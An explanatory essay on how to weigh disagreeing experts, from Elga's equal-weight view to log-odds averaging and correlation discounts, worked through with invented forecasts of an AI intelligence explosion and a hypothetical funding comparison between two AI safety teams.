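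In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defended a general rule of this kind, the equal-weight view. He asked readers to imagine watching horse races with a friend who seems to be an equally good judge of who won. If you could reasonably be 70% sure you were right each time you disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements you would be confident that you had been right about 70 times and your friend about 30. You would conclude that you were the better judge without checking a single result, which Elga calls absurd.

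The rule weights each person's opinion by how likely you thought they were to be right *before* you worked through the question, given the circumstances of the disagreement. If you calculate your share of a modest dinner as $28 and your friend says $280, you can keep your answer, because you would have said beforehand that an answer that looks crazy to you is probably wrong. The same reasoning covers people you consider better or worse judges than yourself.

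Elga denies that the rule requires people to give up their convictions about most political and scientific controversies. It seems to require this because intelligent people disagree about those controversies.

Christensen also considered two doctors who have seen the same evidence about a patient. One gives a diagnosis a 65% probability and the other 35%, because the first cares more about simplicity and the second more about how well a theory fits the data. If the first doctor's treatment is excruciatingly painful, that doctor can't justify it while saying that the opposite conclusion is just as well supported. The sceptics and worried participants differed in a similar way about how far to trust long theoretical arguments. Someone who spends money or makes policy based on one side's weighting must either think that weighting is better or move toward the other side.

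*Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence* (Kelly, 2010) rejects the equal-weight view. Kelly accepts that two people who disagree about which horse won should both suspend judgement, but he objects that, under this view, only what people believe matters, and not how well the evidence supports it. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%, but two people misread it and arrive at 80% and 90%. They could split the difference and settle on 85%, and the equal-weight view would count that as reasonable. On Kelly's "Total Evidence View", the right answer depends on both the original evidence and the fact that other people disagree.

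The equal-weight view also has a problem when applied to itself. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that not everyone believes it. Somebody who holds it therefore has to become less confident in it because other philosophers disagree.

On the equal-weight view, people should decide how far they trust each group before looking at its conclusions about an intelligence explosion. Kelly thinks they should also examine the evidence. For example, the estimates of the returns to research effort are too weak to justify near-certainty, so a group that is nearly certain deserves less weight. Kelly's view seems the better account of what is reasonable, but it helps people less when they can't tell which reading of the evidence is correct.

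### Tests for an outsider

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between rival experts without becoming an expert. He discussed five kinds of evidence:

1. The experts' arguments. A novice often can't judge the premises, but can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. A quick, smooth reply is weaker evidence, since a skilled debater can sound well informed.
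2. Agreement from other experts. This counts only if they reached their opinions at least partly independently.
3. Other experts' opinions of the two rivals, including their qualifications.
4. Interests and biases. Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.
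5. Track records. Most people today can't check a prediction that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone in the city that day can. Goldman thought this might be the novice's best source of evidence.

None of the tests clearly favours one group here. Track records favour AI experts over superforecasters on the pace of AI progress, but nobody has a track record of forecasting intelligence explosions or a degree in the subject. Financial interests are a reason to discount the views of company employees, though not to ignore them. Both sides have left an important objection unanswered, since neither has shown whether research labour can replace computing power. The tests can justify giving one group somewhat more weight than another, but not relying on one group alone.

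### The dispute about modesty

Gregory Lewis, who posted his argument on LessWrong as Thrasymachus, thinks that in nearly all cases people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally good judge, and much less than that of real experts. In his example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice, an equally good judge, is 40% sure. An onlooker with no other information should say 60%, because over thousands of trees, averaging the two estimates would be more accurate than favouring either person's. Adam and Beatrice know this too, so they should also say 60%.

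People often object that the experts are biased, and Lewis responds by asking, "How are you better?" Ideology may distort economists' views, for example, but it can distort an amateur's just as easily, and the economists at least know more economics.

Yudkowsky disagrees. He advises people to spend most of their time on the question itself and to judge other people's reliability from experience. He once spent about two months writing a training exercise, although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised him to improvise one and see what happened. The exercise failed. After that, he was much more hesitant to keep disagreeing with her once she had heard his reasons, but he doesn't think he owes everyone the same deference.

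Yudkowsky's main objection to a general rule of modesty is that it makes people ignore what they know about themselves. For example, dreamers usually think they are awake, so if people spend a third of their time asleep, someone who considered only the feeling of being awake would have to give a 33% chance that they were dreaming. People who are awake have much better evidence than that. Similarly, he thinks that someone who has practised careful reasoning may take that into account, even if a crank would claim the same.

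In *Living in an Inadequate World*, he also warns sloppy thinkers against using this permission as an excuse to dismiss experts: "You will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it."

Following Lewis would mean averaging the experts and giving almost no weight to one's own opinion of the growth models. But it is hard to decide who the experts are. Lewis gives a similar example from the early 1940s, when specialists in explosives would probably have said that a vastly more powerful bomb was impossible, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it was possible. The relevant experts on an intelligence explosion could be AI researchers, economists or forecasters, and these groups give different answers.

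Yudkowsky's advice suits people with the time and skill to check the arguments. Somebody who has only read about AI research should probably follow Lewis more closely, and move away from the average mainly on evidence the experts had not seen. Lewis also suggests keeping two numbers. One is based on your own reading of the arguments, and you tell it to other people so that they can combine it with their own. The other takes everybody's views into account, and you act on it.

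### Averaging three forecasts

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose three groups estimate the chance of an intelligence explosion by the end of 2035:

| Group | Probability (invented) | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Academic AI researchers | 15% | 0.18 | −1.73 |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 |

The plain average is (60 + 15 + 10) ÷ 3, or about 28%. Many forecasters average log-odds instead:

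1. Divide each probability by the chance that the event won't happen. For 60%, the odds are 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5.
2. Take the natural logarithm. The result is 0 for a probability of 50%, positive above that and negative below it.
3. Average the three logarithms, which gives −1.18.
4. Turn the average back into odds, e^(−1.18) ≈ 0.31, and then into a probability, 0.31 ÷ 1.31 ≈ 24%.

The two methods differ because log-odds measure how many times larger one set of odds is than another. Suppose the superforecasters had said 1% instead of 10%. Their forecast would be only nine percentage points lower, so the plain average would drop from 28% to 25%. But their odds would fall by a factor of 11, so the log-odds average would drop from 24% to 12%. At 0.1%, the plain average would still be 25%, while the log-odds average would be 6%.

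Which method is better depends on why the groups disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the plain average is right if one expert is correct and you have no idea which one. A plain average is also less affected by one extremely low estimate. In the post's example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Averaging log-odds gives each event 32.5%, and these add up to only 97.5%. But readers replied that averaging log-odds had worked better than plain averaging on real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

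Both methods fail if the experts have found separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each independently discovers something that lowers their estimate to 25%. Any average of their estimates is 25%, but someone who knows about both discoveries should estimate 10%.

### Discounting shared sources

Suppose each group has 20 members. Many of the safety researchers learned about AI from the same essays, so their opinions are not 20 separate pieces of evidence. Goldman illustrates this with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the followers would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, their agreement adds nothing to his opinion. An additional expert adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

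Few researchers are blind followers, so a partial discount makes more sense. If *n* people are equally accurate and *c* is the correlation between their errors, together they are worth

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*)

independent people. When *c* is 0, all 20 count. When *c* is 1, they count as one person. The total can never exceed 1/*c*, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand people are worth less than two independent ones.

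| Group of 20 | Correlation (invented) | Worth how many independent people |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Academic AI researchers | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Superforecasters | 0.3 | 3.0 |

With these weights, the log-odds average falls from 24% to 19%, and the plain average from 28% to 23%. But nobody has measured the correlations, and the calculation assumes that the groups don't influence one another. If the superforecasters had relied heavily on surveys of academics, those two groups should get less weight, and the estimate would rise again. If those two groups together got the same weight as the safety researchers, the log-odds average would be 31%.

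### New evidence and different weights

Now suppose a laboratory runs an experiment and finds that AI researchers with small computing budgets can discover nearly as much as those with large ones. Suppose also that this result is twice as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 2. If we start from the equal-weight log-odds average, the odds double from 0.31 to 0.62, and the probability rises from 24% to about 38%. If we start from the plain average, the probability rises from 28% to 44%.

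The table repeats the calculation with different weights:

| Weight given to the safety researchers (invented) | Plain average | Log-odds average | Log-odds average after the new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 12% | 22% |
| Half as much as each other group | 22% | 18% | 31% |
| The same as each other group | 28% | 24% | 38% |
| Twice as much as each other group | 36% | 31% | 48% |
| All of it | 60% | 60% | 75% |

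For these three forecasts, the averaging method matters least. Switching methods changes the estimate by at most about five percentage points before the new evidence and six points after it, though the choice would matter much more if one group had given an extreme figure such as 1%. Raising the safety researchers' weight from half to double changes the log-odds average by 13 points, and the new evidence changes it by 14. The largest change comes from ignoring the safety researchers or listening only to them, which gives estimates from 12% to 60% even before the new evidence. Unless one of the forecasts is extreme, time is therefore better spent judging how far to trust each group and how strong the evidence is than choosing a formula.

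### Deciding whether to fund a team

A small team is worth funding, in the sense used here, if it does more good per dollar than the best other use of the money. That depends on much more than the chance of an intelligence explosion. A donor needs to estimate the chances that the danger is real, that the team's work is relevant to it, and that the work succeeds, as well as how much of the danger a success would remove, what would happen without the team, and the cost. Suppose the best other use lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 for every $1 million.

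Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 30% if there is an intelligence explosion and 10% if there isn't. With a 38% chance of an explosion, the overall chance of a catastrophe is 0.38 × 30% + 0.62 × 10%, or about 18%.

One hypothetical team, the testers, looks for dangerous behaviour in new AI models and publishes what it finds. Another, the duplicators, works on a training method that several frontier laboratories are already developing.

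| Input (all invented) | Testers | Duplicators |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the work is relevant | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that it succeeds, if relevant | 30% | 10% |
| Share of the danger that a success removes | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that nobody else would have done it | 50% | 5% |
| Cost | $5 million | $10 million |

If there is a 10% chance of an explosion, the overall danger is 12%. The testers then lower the chance of a catastrophe by

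12% × 50% × 30% × 1% × 50% = 9 in 100,000.

For $5 million, that is 1.8 in 100,000 per $1 million, which beats the other use of the money. The next table shows the same calculation for other chances of an explosion:

| Chance of an explosion | Overall danger | Testers, per $1 million | Duplicators, per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.5 in 100,000 | 0.025 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 12% | 1.8 | 0.030 |
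| 38% | 18% | 2.6 | 0.044 |
| 60% | 22% | 3.3 | 0.055 |
| 100% | 30% | 4.5 | 0.075 |

Neither funding decision depends on how likely an explosion is. The testers are worth funding even if an explosion is impossible, because AI could be dangerous without one. Even if an explosion is certain, the duplicators would have only a tiny chance of preventing an enormous loss, and the other use of the money would do at least 13 times as much good. The averaging method also hardly matters here, since using 44% instead of 38% would raise the testers' result only from 2.6 to 2.8.

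A higher chance of an explosion can even make a team less valuable. Suppose the testers' work has a 50% chance of being relevant if there is no explosion but only a 5% chance if there is one, because events would move too fast for anyone to act on their reports. With a 10% chance of an explosion, they achieve 1.4 in 100,000 per $1 million. With a 60% chance, they achieve only 0.9, and the donor should choose the other use of the money. A team whose work needs ten years could also become less valuable if an explosion were likely within five.

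### Common errors

People often count signatures. Suppose 180 more safety researchers endorsed the invented 60% figure. A plain average over all 240 people would rise from 28% to 52%. But at a correlation of 0.5, the safety researchers would count as 2.0 independent people instead of 1.9, so the estimate should hardly change. The signatories of an open letter are also a selected group, since people who disagree don't sign.

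Another error is to treat the average as well established. The 24% in the example combines the estimates of one group that expects an explosion and two that don't, and none of the three believes the chance is 24%. A single good experiment could change the figure a lot, whereas a 50% estimate for a fair coin is unlikely to change until someone sees the coin land. A government using the 24% figure should therefore check whether its plan would still make sense at 10% and at 60%.

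Double-counting is harder to notice. A reader who reads about the same experiment in two newspapers and doubles the odds each time ends up at 55% instead of 38%. Updating on the experiment also double-counts it if the groups already knew about it when they gave their estimates. Opinions can be double-counted too. Suppose Adam says 80%, and Beatrice and Charlie each privately think 40%, so the average is 53%. If Beatrice hears Adam's estimate first and reports 60%, the average becomes 60%, because Adam's opinion counts both directly and through Beatrice's. This is why Lewis wants people to report their own reading of the evidence separately.

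Finally, people choose experts by their conclusions. A reader who finds an intelligence explosion absurd might decide that anyone who expects one is a poor judge, and so give the safety researchers no weight. The resulting estimate of 12% then seems to confirm the reader's view. A believer can dismiss the sceptics in the same way and get 60%. Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, defends the principle that people should judge their opponents' credentials independently of their own reasoning about the disputed question. In practice, that means writing down the weights, and the reasons for them, before looking up what each group believes.
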